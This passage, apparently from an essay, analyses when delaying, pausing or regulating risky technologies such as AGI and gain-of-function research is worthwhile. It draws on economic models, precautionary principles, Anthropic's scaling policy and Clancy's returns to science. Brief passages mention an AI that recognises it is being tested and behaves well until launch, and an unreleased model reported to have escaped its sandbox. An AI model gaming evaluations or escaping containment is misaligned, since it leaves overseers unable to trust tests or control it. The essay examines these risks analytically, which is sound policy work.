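In this model, people learn about the danger equally quickly whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and doubts that it applies to many of AI's harms. Researchers can test a drug before it goes on sale, but it is much harder to predict how a social media algorithm will change people's behaviour, or whether students will lose motivation when AI can do their assignments.

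Gans's own model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it, rising from zero with no adoption to 100% with full adoption. The table applies his model, without discounting, to a technology with a benefit of 100 per period and, if it is harmful, damage of 600 per period.

| How people learn | Can they undo adoption? | Best choice in the first period |
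|---|---|---|
| They don't | Yes or no | Adopt fully if the chance of harm is below 17% |
| By using it | Yes | Adopt fully below 29% |
| By using it | No | Adopt fully below 9%, partly from 9% to 19%, not at all above that |
| Perfect lab tests | Yes | Adopt fully below 17%, otherwise wait |
| Perfect lab tests | No | Adopt fully below 9%, otherwise wait |

When people learn about a technology by using it and can undo adoption, the chance to learn is a reason to adopt it sooner. At a 25% chance of harm, full adoption loses an expected 50 in the first period, but there is a 75% chance that people will discover the technology is safe and gain another 100 in the second. That adds an expected 75, which outweighs the loss. Full adoption is worthwhile up to a 29% chance of harm. (A sign error in the formula in Gans's 2024 draft would raise this limit to 40%.) When people can't undo adoption, an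 optimist should slow down and a pessimist should run a limited experiment.

Companies face a similar choice even when nothing disastrous can happen. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models business adoption and shows that a firm does better to run a small trial now and delay full deployment if it expects much better AI soon and can learn from the trial. Deploying today's AI everywhere makes more sense if the firm's staff would learn a great deal from it.

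Gans has in mind harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. His argument for learning by use does not extend to a superintelligence that might kill everyone. Trying it in only a tenth of the economy wouldn't confine the damage to that tenth, and if it did kill everyone, nobody would be left to use what the trial showed. People can learn from weaker systems instead, but they have to judge whether the lessons will apply to stronger ones.

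### A speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. The regulator's decision in this model is also harder because the developer may know more about the technology than she does, and may care less about the harm or gain more from success than society does.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how quickly she would expand the technology herself, using only what she knows, and makes that the maximum pace. She changes the limit as evidence arrives, and the developer may go more slowly. They prove that no other rule gives a better guarantee against the worst case, whatever extra information the developer has. They also show that it is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

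The rule's guarantee protects society from what the regulator doesn't know about the developer, but not from errors in her own estimate of the danger. She sets the speed limit by maximising expected value using that estimate, so if it is far too low, the limit will be far too high.

### Letting tests set the date

Bostrom also considers a version of his multiphase model in which developers don't know how dangerous their system is but can learn by testing it. When AGI first becomes available, its risk of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work then reduces the risk, and developers run a new test each time it falls by another fifth. A system with a 40% risk has a 40% chance of failing the test.

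The average risk at the start is 50%. By the first test, safety work has lowered this to 40%. If the system passes, the developers should lower their estimate to 24%, and if it fails, they should raise it to 64%. Without any test results, the average would fall to 32% by the second test. The estimate becomes 13% after two passes, 45% after one pass and one failure, and 56% after two failures.

Bostrom calculates the best policy for deciding after each result whether to launch or keep working, since no fixed launch date can suit all of these results. He compares it with the best fixed pause for a developer who starts out equally uncertain but runs no tests. Under the flexible policy, the developer launches early if the system keeps passing tests and late if it keeps failing them. The launch usually comes within a year or two unless the system was very dangerous at the start. Testing always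 raises expected welfare, sometimes by shortening the wait and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch.

The gain is small in percentage terms, which Bostrom attributes partly to his assumption that the tests are rare and weak. They are good at exposing a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, since systems with those risks pass 90% and 80% of the time. If AGI is five years away, developers would run the first two tests about two and seven months after it arrived, and the third about a year after that. Better or more frequent tests could therefore make the gain much larger.

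But the tests could also be worse than Bostrom assumes. If a dangerous AI recognised that it was being tested and behaved well until launch, it would pass as easily as a safe one, and developers would learn nothing from a pass. He also stresses that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. In the first example, a company that would launch regardless of the results would lose an expected 9 by waiting and gain nothing.

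### When waiting costs more than it teaches

Developers also don't know how much safer a delay will make their systems. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) studies a regulator who promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and, so that a rival doesn't catch up, to delay development by no more than a year. Nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides, so Gan's numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

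In his scenario, the most advanced system would start with about 57 times the permitted risk, so research has to halve the risk almost six times. If the lab used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them about 17 months. Development is allowed to take up to 30 months, with 18 at full speed and 12 of delay. If safety research were only half as productive, the halvings would take 34 months and the regulator would have to break one of the promises.

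Pausing is also dangerous. Gan distinguishes the danger of building a stronger model, which stops during a pause, from the danger of running existing models, which continues. If running them carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each month, a year's pause carries an 11% risk unless safety research lowers it during that time. In the first example, waiting was completely safe. If waiting carried a risk of the same −500 disaster, and launching now would avoid that risk, waiting would stop being worthwhile once the risk exceeded 7%, even if people were certain to learn the truth at the end.

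## Should institutions follow rules instead of calculating each case?

Gan's regulator promises in advance to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to limit the delay. If breaking one of these promises later looks better on a new calculation, she is supposed to keep it anyway. That looks odd to a utilitarian, since she may be turning down the better option.

### The standard and the method

Utilitarians have long separated what makes a decision right from the method people should use to reach it. John Stuart Mill compared moral rules to the nautical almanac, which is calculated before sailors go to sea. R. M. Hare argued that only an "archangel", with perfect information and no bias, could safely judge every case by its consequences, and that the rest of us do more good by mostly following sound general rules.

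Suppose, for example, that the islanders' biologists design many viruses. Half carry a 1% risk of killing everyone, and releasing one of these gains an expected 5.9 million years of life. The other half carry a 5% risk, and releasing one loses an expected 10.5 million. A careful board that approves 90% of the first kind and 20% of the second gains an average of 1.6 million years per virus, so it does better than a ban on all releases, which gains nothing.

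Now suppose the board members own shares in the company that makes the viruses, and they approve 60% of the dangerous ones. The average virus then causes a net loss of about half a million years, so the ban is better, even though it also blocks every virus worth releasing. This can happen without anyone on the board lying, because people who gain from a project tend to find the optimistic estimate more convincing.

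Rules also make it easier to hold institutions accountable. An outsider can see whether the board released a virus despite a ban, but can't easily tell whether an estimate of 1% was honest.

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought it was "rule worship" to keep a rule when breaking it would do more good. His criticism is fair if an official knows this, but usually she only believes it, and her belief comes from the kind of calculation that the rule exists to guard against. An institution can still allow exceptions, as long as someone with less to gain approves them.

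But somebody has to choose the rule, and a new technology has no established rules to copy. Setting a limit of 1% or 0.1% also requires a calculation. The people who set the limit early know less than those who apply it later, but they are also under less pressure to approve the technology.

### The unilateralist's curse

The case for rules is stronger when several people can each act alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue that if each member of a group acts on her own judgment, the group will undertake a risky initiative more often than it should, even when every member wants what is best for everyone. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

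Suppose a project's true value is −1, so it would do harm. Each actor's estimate of the value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and she goes ahead if her estimate is above zero. One actor makes a large enough mistake 16% of the time. If five actors judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.84⁵ = 58%

With 20 actors, it is 97%. The table compares some rules for the group of five, including how they treat a good project with a value of +1.

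| Rule | Bad project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One actor decides for everyone | 16% | 84% |
| Any of the five may go ahead | 58% | over 99% |
| Any may go ahead, but only if her estimate is above 0.8 | 17% | 99% |
| A majority must be in favour | 3% | 97% |
| The average of the five estimates must be above zero | 1% | 99% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Giving everyone a veto prevents nearly all bad projects but also most good ones. Voting or pooling estimates works much better. The 0.8 rule is useful when the actors can't talk to each other, because each can use it alone to correct for the unilateralist's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the problem to an auction, where the winner has probably paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. A sensible bidder allows for this in advance.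 *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly argues that the curse affects only agents who ignore what they could infer from others' decisions not to act.

Pooling estimates also has limits, because it doesn't remove errors the actors share. If all five rely on the same faulty study, they are no better than one. If they all stand to profit and their estimates are too high by 0.5 as a result, the chance that at least one goes ahead with the bad project rises to 84%. Averaging their estimates lowers this to 13%, compared with 1% without the bias.

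Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, which says that people in this position should defer to the group to some extent. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who act without society's consent have mostly done good. It also quotes Bostrom and his co-authors, who admit that history does not clearly support their principle. Dissidents and inventors have often been right when most people around them disagreed.

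The objection is weaker when nobody can undo the harm. If a maverick's idea is reversible, others can copy it if it is good and drop it if it is bad, so letting mavericks try is a good policy overall. Schubert (2022) gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia, leaks about weapons technology, and possible geoengineering by a single country as examples of the curse. In those cases, one person or government can make a mistake that everyone else has to live with. A company that launched a dangerous superintelligence would be another example, and the company most likely to launch first is the one with the lowest estimate of the danger.

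### Three versions of the precautionary principle

The most common rule for new technologies is the precautionary principle, but people use the name for very different rules. In the mildest version, the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. A utilitarian can accept this without changing their method, because an expected value calculation already gives weight to unproven harms.

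A stronger version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce the technology. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and environmental campaigners issued in 1998, took this position. Utilitarians have a good reason to support it, because developers know the most about their own products and have little reason to look for dangers if the burden lies on the public.

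A rule that developers must prove a technology safe has to specify how much proof is enough. If a product has passed n independent trials without a disaster, we can be 95% confident that the risk per use is below about 3/n. It therefore takes about 300 trials to show that the risk is below 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Drug developers can run that many trials, but developers of a superintelligence that might kill everyone the first time cannot, so they would have to rely on arguments and on tests of weaker systems. If regulators refuse to accept those, the rule becomes a permanent ban. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Benefit-Cost Analysis & Emerging Technologies* (2018) summarises the work of Brian Mannix, who opposes shifting the burden of proof to developers for new techniques in bioengineering, such as making a species of mosquito extinct. He thinks cost-benefit analysis,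 properly understood, is the right way to judge them.

The strongest version ignores probability and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin. It fails in the same way as scoring a violated right at minus infinity. The slightest chance of disaster rules an option out, and if every option carries some chance of disaster, maximin can't rank them.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

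The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a broader form of this objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Strong versions of the principle forbid any step that creates a risk of serious harm, but regulation creates such risks too. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and one that delays a drug may lose patients whom the drug would have saved. Applied consistently, the principle forbids both the technology and the ban. Sunstein thinks people find it helpful only because they overlook some of the risks, especially the familiar ones that continue if nothing changes.

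This objection is decisive against the strongest version of the precautionary principle, but defenders have narrower versions. Sunstein himself accepts a principle against catastrophe, which gives special weight to the worst outcomes when experts can't assign probabilities to them, but still considers the costs of precautions. The philosopher Daniel Steel requires that a precaution pass the same version of the principle used to justify it. For example, if a slight suspicion of harm justifies banning a pesticide, then a slight suspicion that the ban would cause a famine rules out the ban.

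Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) borrows from Rawls the conditions for using maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Gardiner's version applies the rule only if we have no reliable probabilities, we care little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and the risky option could have an unacceptable outcome. The dangers must also be realistic, which excludes fears such as that dropping a pencil will end the world.

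These conditions fit the islanders' virus quite well. Nobody knows how likely the mutation is, and an extra year matters little to someone who already expects 40. They fit superintelligence less well if Bostrom is right about the benefits. Ada, who can expect ten more years, cares a great deal about the chance of living for centuries, so the second condition fails for her. It holds for someone who would be content with an ordinary lifespan and mainly wants humanity to survive. People who disagree about whose gains matter, and how much, will therefore also disagree about whether Gardiner's principle applies to superintelligence.

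*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) uses the precautionary principle to argue for a duty of caution about AGI. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for over 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years and already threaten themselves with extinction. Klotz infers that general intelligence may be bad for the survival of any species that has it, and that even well-aligned AGI would share the problem. But if that is true, going without AGI is dangerous too, because a generally intelligent species already controls the world's nuclear weapons. This supports Sunstein's point, since the argument gives us a reason to worry both about building AGI and about not building it.

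### Making viruses more dangerous

US policy on gain-of-function research is an unusually complete test of these ideas, because officials have tried a pause, a commissioned cost-benefit study, a checklist and a ban. In this research, scientists alter a pathogen in ways that make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. They hope to learn which natural strains could start a pandemic and to prepare vaccines, but an altered strain could escape.

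The argument began in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in this way. The pause affected 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later allowed ten of them to continue.

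Expert estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than three million. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that a year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1-in-10,000 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting a pandemic, which meant at least 2,000 expected deaths. Fouchier replied that his laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Averaging the two estimates gives roughly half the higher one, or at least 1,000 expected deaths for each year of work. Fouchier knew his laboratory's precautions best but also had the most to lose from a ban.

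The government commissioned a risk-benefit assessment from the company Gryphon Scientific. The assessment, more than 1,000 pages long, mostly compared altered strains with natural ones, because there was too little data on laboratory accidents to estimate absolute probabilities well. This helped to show which experiments were riskier than others, but it could not show whether any experiment's benefits exceeded its expected harm, as a simple cost-benefit analysis requires.

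The NIH also commissioned an ethical review from the philosopher Michael Selgelid. He listed several criteria for judging experiments, including how important the research is, whether its benefits are in proportion to its risks, how far scientists have reduced the risks and can manage them, who bears them, and whether the decision is democratic. He placed studies on a spectrum of acceptability rather than drawing a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable ones. This approach covers more of what matters than a calculation of expected deaths does, but it relies heavily on the judgment of whoever places a study on the spectrum.

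When the NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a checklist with eight conditions. Among other things, the benefits had to justify the risks, there had to be no safer way to answer the same question, and the laboratory had to show that it could do the work safely. Officials still compared costs with benefits, but a favourable comparison could not override the other conditions. The weak point was the referral step, because the NIH funded the research and also decided which proposals to refer for review. It referred only a handful.

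In May 2025, the day before a broader oversight policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research". It ended federal funding for this research in countries of concern, such as China, and required agencies to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years. The order gave officials 120 days to replace the oversight policy, but they missed the deadline that September.

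The NIH had to decide what counted as dangerous. In July 2025, *Science* reported that the agency had suspended dozens of studies, including work on tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year. A ban is easier to enforce than a calculation, but officials still need judgment to decide what it covers, and patients suffer if it covers too much. The ban is much easier to defend for experiments that could start a pandemic than for work on bacteria that are already widespread. A single mistake in a pandemic experiment could kill millions, and estimates of the risk differ a million-fold.

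### Anthropic drops an unconditional promise

AI developers write most of their own rules. In 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed safeguards for each level of AI capability. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development if it could not meet the requirements in time. This was a threshold rule that Anthropic was supposed to follow regardless of what other developers did.

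The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that promise. The company now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It justifies the change by citing a "collective action problem": if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

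Under the new policy, Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments. Anthropic will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

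This kind of argument is often called a safety case. It is more flexible than a fixed list of safeguards, which Anthropic had found too rigid for future models. But the company admits that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and it would prefer outside bodies to judge.

Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, so the policy includes something close to a simple cost-benefit analysis. The chief executive and a senior safety officer make the decision. If they rely heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the risk that other developers already create, the company's board and an independent trust must also approve the report. This check is sensible because every developer can make the same claim.

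The collective action argument depends on how much a careful company's presence improves its rivals' safety. Suppose five developers each have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of each other. The total risk is 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18.5%. If one stops and the others don't change, the risk falls to 15.1%. But if its absence makes the other four less careful and raises their risk to 5% each, the total is 18.5% again, and stopping achieves nothing. The careful company is therefore right to continue only if its presence makes every rival at least a fifth safer than it would be without the company. That is possible, but nobody has measured it, and the company has a strong interest in believing it.

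Reactions to the change were mixed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar promises. A commenter replied that the original had read as an unconditional promise, and that making it conditional was a "massive" change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no company's safety promises were worth anything.

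The critics have the stronger argument about the value of rules. A promise to pause is useful because it binds the company when pausing is expensive. If the company can rewrite the promise as that moment approaches, outsiders can't rely on it, even if the reasons for rewriting it are good. Anthropic changed the policy four more times between April and July 2026, and three of the changes affected the definitions of its thresholds. It made the changes publicly, and one of them gave the independent trust more power over outside reviews. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also states that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in situations that its commitments do not cover.

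### Pauses without a rule

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company also moved early training of its next model from November to January, which gave it six more weeks to work on safety and security. It will wait 14 days before using any newly trained AI to do research on future models. Amodei described the training delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger.

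The company made these decisions 11 days after its shares began trading, when delay was expensive. They are evidence that a developer can be cautious without a rule forcing it to be, but we can't infer from them what the company would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models. Reacting to accidents works well enough only if the first accident is small. Acemoglu and Lensman's model has the same weakness, because people in it learn mainly from whether a disaster has happened.

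OpenAI has since proposed rules for all developers. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would concern whether people can reliably monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It argues that common standards would let developers be careful without losing ground to rivals, and cites its own losses from pausing in September.

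A shared threshold directly addresses the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic developer can no longer decide for the rest. Outsiders could also check a model's perplexity. But perplexity measures ability, not danger, and a model that can use tools and act by itself may be far more dangerous than one that predicts text equally well but can only produce text.

Amodei (2026) also wants binding rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls for a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside each company, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of progress. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He argues that AI does not carry a fixed chance of disaster, because careful developers can make the risk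 much smaller.

This is a fair criticism of models that treat the risk as given, but in Bostrom's timing model safety work lowers the risk. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The company would then be judging its own case, which rules are supposed to prevent. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by trying to lead on safety while leading on capability, Anthropic encourages its rivals to race on both.

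### How a pause can go wrong

A rule that delays a technology can kill people the technology would have saved. If a six-week delay also postponed a cure for ageing by six weeks, about 7 million people would die in the meantime. To save as many people now alive, the delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points. That seems a small reduction to expect from six weeks of safety work. But a company's delay protects hardly anyone if a rival launches first.

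Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause, or even a campaign for one, could make things worse. If the pause comes too early, for example, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. If campaigners fail to get a pause and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to their warnings.

A pause may also lead developers to continue in secret or move to less cooperative countries. If there is an exemption for national security, AI research may shift to the armed forces, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less democratic oversight. An international agreement could lead some countries to cheat and others to accuse them of cheating, and its enforcement could help a government become totalitarian. Calls for a pause might intensify the competition by showing how important the technology is.

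A pause can also do harm. If chips and algorithms keep improving while nobody trains large models, AI may advance suddenly when the pause ends, and society will have had no chance to get used to weaker systems. During the pause, people remain exposed to dangers that better AI might have reduced. Bostrom also mentions economic recession, political violence, paperwork that replaces real safety work, and an industry that unites against its critics.

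Finally, he worries that a short pause could become permanent. He compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. She would have to discount the future at a constant rate of about 50% a minute for that alone to explain her behaviour. Governments could similarly extend the pause at each deadline.

The list is a good reason to design a pause carefully, but a much weaker reason not to have one, because Bostrom gives no probabilities. Suppose the risk is 20% when AGI arrives and, as in his multiphase model, a 1.3-year pause at that point would cut it by 48%. Suppose also that the risk would rise to 25% if the pause backfired. Allowing for people who die during the pause, it would improve the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch if the chance of backfiring was below about 48%. A one-year pause before AGI that cut the same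 starting risk by 10% would gain almost nothing even if it went well, so a small chance of backfiring would make it a mistake.

The case for a pause also depends on who pauses. Bostrom most favours a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new bureaucracy and ends when a competitor catches up. But such leads are short. A government moratorium can last longer, but it carries a greater risk of militarisation and of lasting too long. A worldwide ban leaves the fewest places for the work to move to, but it is the most likely to become permanent.

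He suggests a more limited agreement for a case where the United States and China are equally advanced and both are about to build dangerous systems. They could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres are idle. Neither side would have to trust the other's estimate of the risk, and the end date would make a permanent ban less likely. Chips and algorithms could still improve during the pause, so the two governments would also need to agree on how quickly to start again.

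## Does the good record of technology create a presumption in favour of progress?

A pause postpones whatever good a technology would have done. Many people think that past technology has done so much good that the next one deserves the benefit of the doubt. Between 1970 and 2019, world life expectancy rose from 56 to 73 years, and average income almost tripled after inflation. The argument from this record has three steps:

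1. New technology has made people's lives much better on the whole, even though some inventions did great harm.
2. The next technology will probably resemble the earlier ones.
3. So we should expect it to do more good than harm, unless we have specific evidence against it.

Some writers have made this presumption a default for policy. The philosopher Max More proposed the "proactionary principle" in 2004 as a reply to the precautionary principle. Under this principle, governments would count the benefits they lose by restricting a technology, and whoever wants the restriction would bear the burden of proof. The policy analyst Adam Thierer defends "permissionless innovation", which means letting people try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow.

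Both defaults allow exceptions, so we still need to know how much evidence of danger should outweigh the record. Economists who study innovation have seldom asked this. One of them, Matt Clancy, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that his field more or less takes the benefits of science as given. He did too, until he imagined a reform of peer review that brought scientific discoveries forward by a year. If science was about to produce a cheap tool for engineering pandemics, the reform would bring that tool forward by a year too.

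### A year without science

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, compares continuing science as usual with stopping all of it for one year. The pause would leave people in the future with less income and poorer health, but it would also delay by a year what he calls the time of perils, when small groups will be able to make viruses deadlier than any in nature. He leaves out the dangers of AI itself because his question is about academic science, and companies drive most of the progress in AI.

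He introduces the calculation with a parent whose child will be born just as the time of perils begins. Let d be the extra chance that each person dies in any one year of it, and let U be the welfare of a whole life. One more year of peril costs 2dU, because if the child dies, the grandchild will never live either. One more year of science makes the grandchild's life better by a fraction x through higher income and a fraction y through better health. The parent should want science to continue if

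2d < x + y

Clancy estimates that a year of science raises everyone's income by 0.25% permanently, which makes x about 0.125%. He credits science with 56% of the yearly rise in life expectancy, which makes y about 0.26%. The break-even value of d is then about 0.19%.

His full model adds up welfare for the whole world and has four main parts:

- **Welfare.** It rises with the logarithm of income, and a year of healthy life is worth as much as raising 200 people's incomes by 1% for a year.
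- **Delay.** A discovery takes about 20 years to become a technology in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person. The time of perils starts after about 15 years, and an engineered virus could spread everywhere within months.
- **Limits of prediction.** Each year there is a 2% chance that the world changes so much, perhaps because of AI, that past trends stop being a guide. This works like a 2% discount rate, so a benefit 74 years away counts for less than a quarter of its full size.
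- **Danger.** The figures for d come from a forecasting tournament.

Leaving out the new dangers, Clancy finds that a dollar spent on science does 69 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Higher incomes account for 39 of the 69, better health for 25, and the combination of the two for the remaining 5. A simpler version of the model gives 331, mostly because it assumes that a year of science makes the population grow slightly faster for ever. Clancy prefers the lower result and puts the return at roughly 60 to 70.

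That return is high, but it is measured against giving the money to a fairly comfortable person. If welfare follows the logarithm of income, a dollar also does 70 times as much good when it goes to someone living on about $700 a year, so science at the average rate of return is about as good as giving cash to some of the poorest people in the world. Making science work better could be worth far more. In the interview, Clancy supposes that spending $1 billion a year could make the world's $360 billion of science spending 10% more productive. That would be like adding $36 billion of science, with social benefits of about $2.5 trillion. He made up the 10%, but even a hundredth of that improvement would be a very good use of the money.

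### Why millions of deaths do not reverse the result

The tournament took place in 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters, who have an excellent record on short-term questions, and experts on particular dangers, 14 of whom worked on biosecurity. The participants debated and then revised their forecasts. Clancy calculated the yearly risks that these final forecasts implied.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
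|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly chance of death in the time of perils | 0.0021% (170,000 deaths a year) | 0.0385% (3.1 million deaths a year) |
| Return on science, ignoring extinction | 68 | 48 |
| Extra yearly chance of extinction | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Value of the long-run future at which a pause becomes better | 20,000 to 100,000 years of today's global welfare | 100 to 500 years |

Even on the experts' forecast, engineered pandemics reduce the return on science by less than a third. The return would fall to zero only if the extra risk of death were about 0.13% a year, more than three times the experts' figure. That would mean over 10 million deaths every year, roughly the toll of Covid-19 in 2021.

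A model can include three million deaths a year and still come out in favour of science, because stopping science for a year only delays the start of the danger by a year. That saves about three million people once, but the year of lost science leaves everyone afterwards slightly poorer and less healthy than they would have been. In the example of the parent, counting great-grandchildren as well raises the break-even risk from 0.19% to 0.26%, because another generation enjoys the benefits.

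The result also holds under different assumptions about timing. If the perils would begin next year without a pause, the break-even risk in the simpler model falls only from 0.15% to 0.13%. If scientists have already published everything that a bioterrorist needs, a pause can't delay the danger, and science is worth continuing at any level of risk.

### The point at which extinction reverses it

Extinction is different because it would also destroy everything that might come after the time of perils. We can see how Clancy gets the last row of the table if we convert the benefits of science into days. In his preferred model, a year of science is worth about 8 days of the whole world's present welfare on the experts' forecasts, and 11 days on the superforecasters'. These values are small because most of the benefits arrive late and he discounts them heavily.

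If continuing adds a 1-in-4,375 chance of extinction, it risks the whole future for 8 days' worth of welfare. That is a bad gamble if the future is worth more than 8 × 4,375 days, or about 95 years, of welfare. With a gain of 11 days and a 1-in-625,000 chance of extinction, the threshold is about 19,000 years. Under the simpler model, science is worth about 39 days on the experts' forecasts and 53 on the superforecasters', which gives the upper ends of the ranges.

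The time is measured in years of present welfare, which can differ from calendar years. Clancy calculates that if people were ten times as rich as today, each year would count as 2.2 years of present welfare. The discount rate matters much more. If the population stays constant and income grows by 1% a year, the future is worth 95 years of present welfare at a discount rate of 1.4%, and 19,000 years at a rate of 0.05%. On either forecast, therefore, someone who discounts welfare at 2% should continue with science, while someone who counts everyone equally for a billion years should prefer the pause.

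Between these extremes, whether to accept the danger depends on which forecast is right. A person who expects another thousand years at roughly today's level of welfare should accept it if the superforecasters are right, but not if the experts are.

### A 6% chance that faster science is a mistake

Clancy trusts the superforecasters more, and he doubts that slowing science would help much even if the experts are right. He puts the case against faster science at three conditions, which must all hold:

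1. The experts are right about the size of the danger (25%).
2. Scientists have not already made the dangerous discoveries, so the pace of science still matters (50%).
3. Faster science would not also bring an end to the danger sooner (50%).

Multiplying these gives

0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

so he thinks there is about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction. He admits that so precise a figure is "a bit of a fiction".

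Clancy himself says that a 94% chance that faster science is good doesn't settle the matter, because the loss in the other 6% might be enormous. If we multiply the experts' extinction risk by 6.25%, or one-sixteenth, the future has to be sixteen times as valuable before the pause becomes better. That raises the reversal point from 100–500 years of today's global welfare to 1,600–8,000 years. Clancy's optimism about science therefore raises the threshold but does not remove it. Someone who values the future at 1,000 years of present welfare now has reason to continue, but someone who values it at 10,000 years still has reason to pause.

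This calculation ignores what happens in the other cases. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk is so low that including it would make little difference. Leaving out the alternative to the third condition matters more. Clancy thinks this alternative, in which the experts are right and the pace of science matters but faster science ends the danger sooner, is as likely as the bad case. If faster science lowered the risk of extinction there by as much as it raises it in the bad case, the two effects would cancel out, but nobody knows whether they are the same size.

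Clancy declines to make this calculation. He distrusts models that extrapolate far beyond historical experience, and he regards his own as a thought experiment for checking whether our judgments are consistent. He thinks the evidence that faster science raises extinction risk is weak, so he recommends treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals, each with its own policies. He compares this to cutting taxes to encourage growth while subsidising renewable energy to limit climate change.

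Clancy's advice is more defensible than his reluctance to calculate. With his weights, a year of faster science adds about a 1-in-70,000 chance of extinction. Shulman and Thornley's package of safety measures was supposed to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 1 in 1,000. If even one in 70 of the catastrophes it prevented would have been extinction, the package would offset the extinction risk from the year of faster science. But a utilitarian who puts an enormous value on the future would buy the safety package and still refuse the faster science. Clancy avoids that conclusion by refusing to let distant possibilities decide, but a simple cost-benefit analysis doesn't justify this unless he also discounts those possibilities or expects the effects to cancel out.

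### How did the forecasters do?

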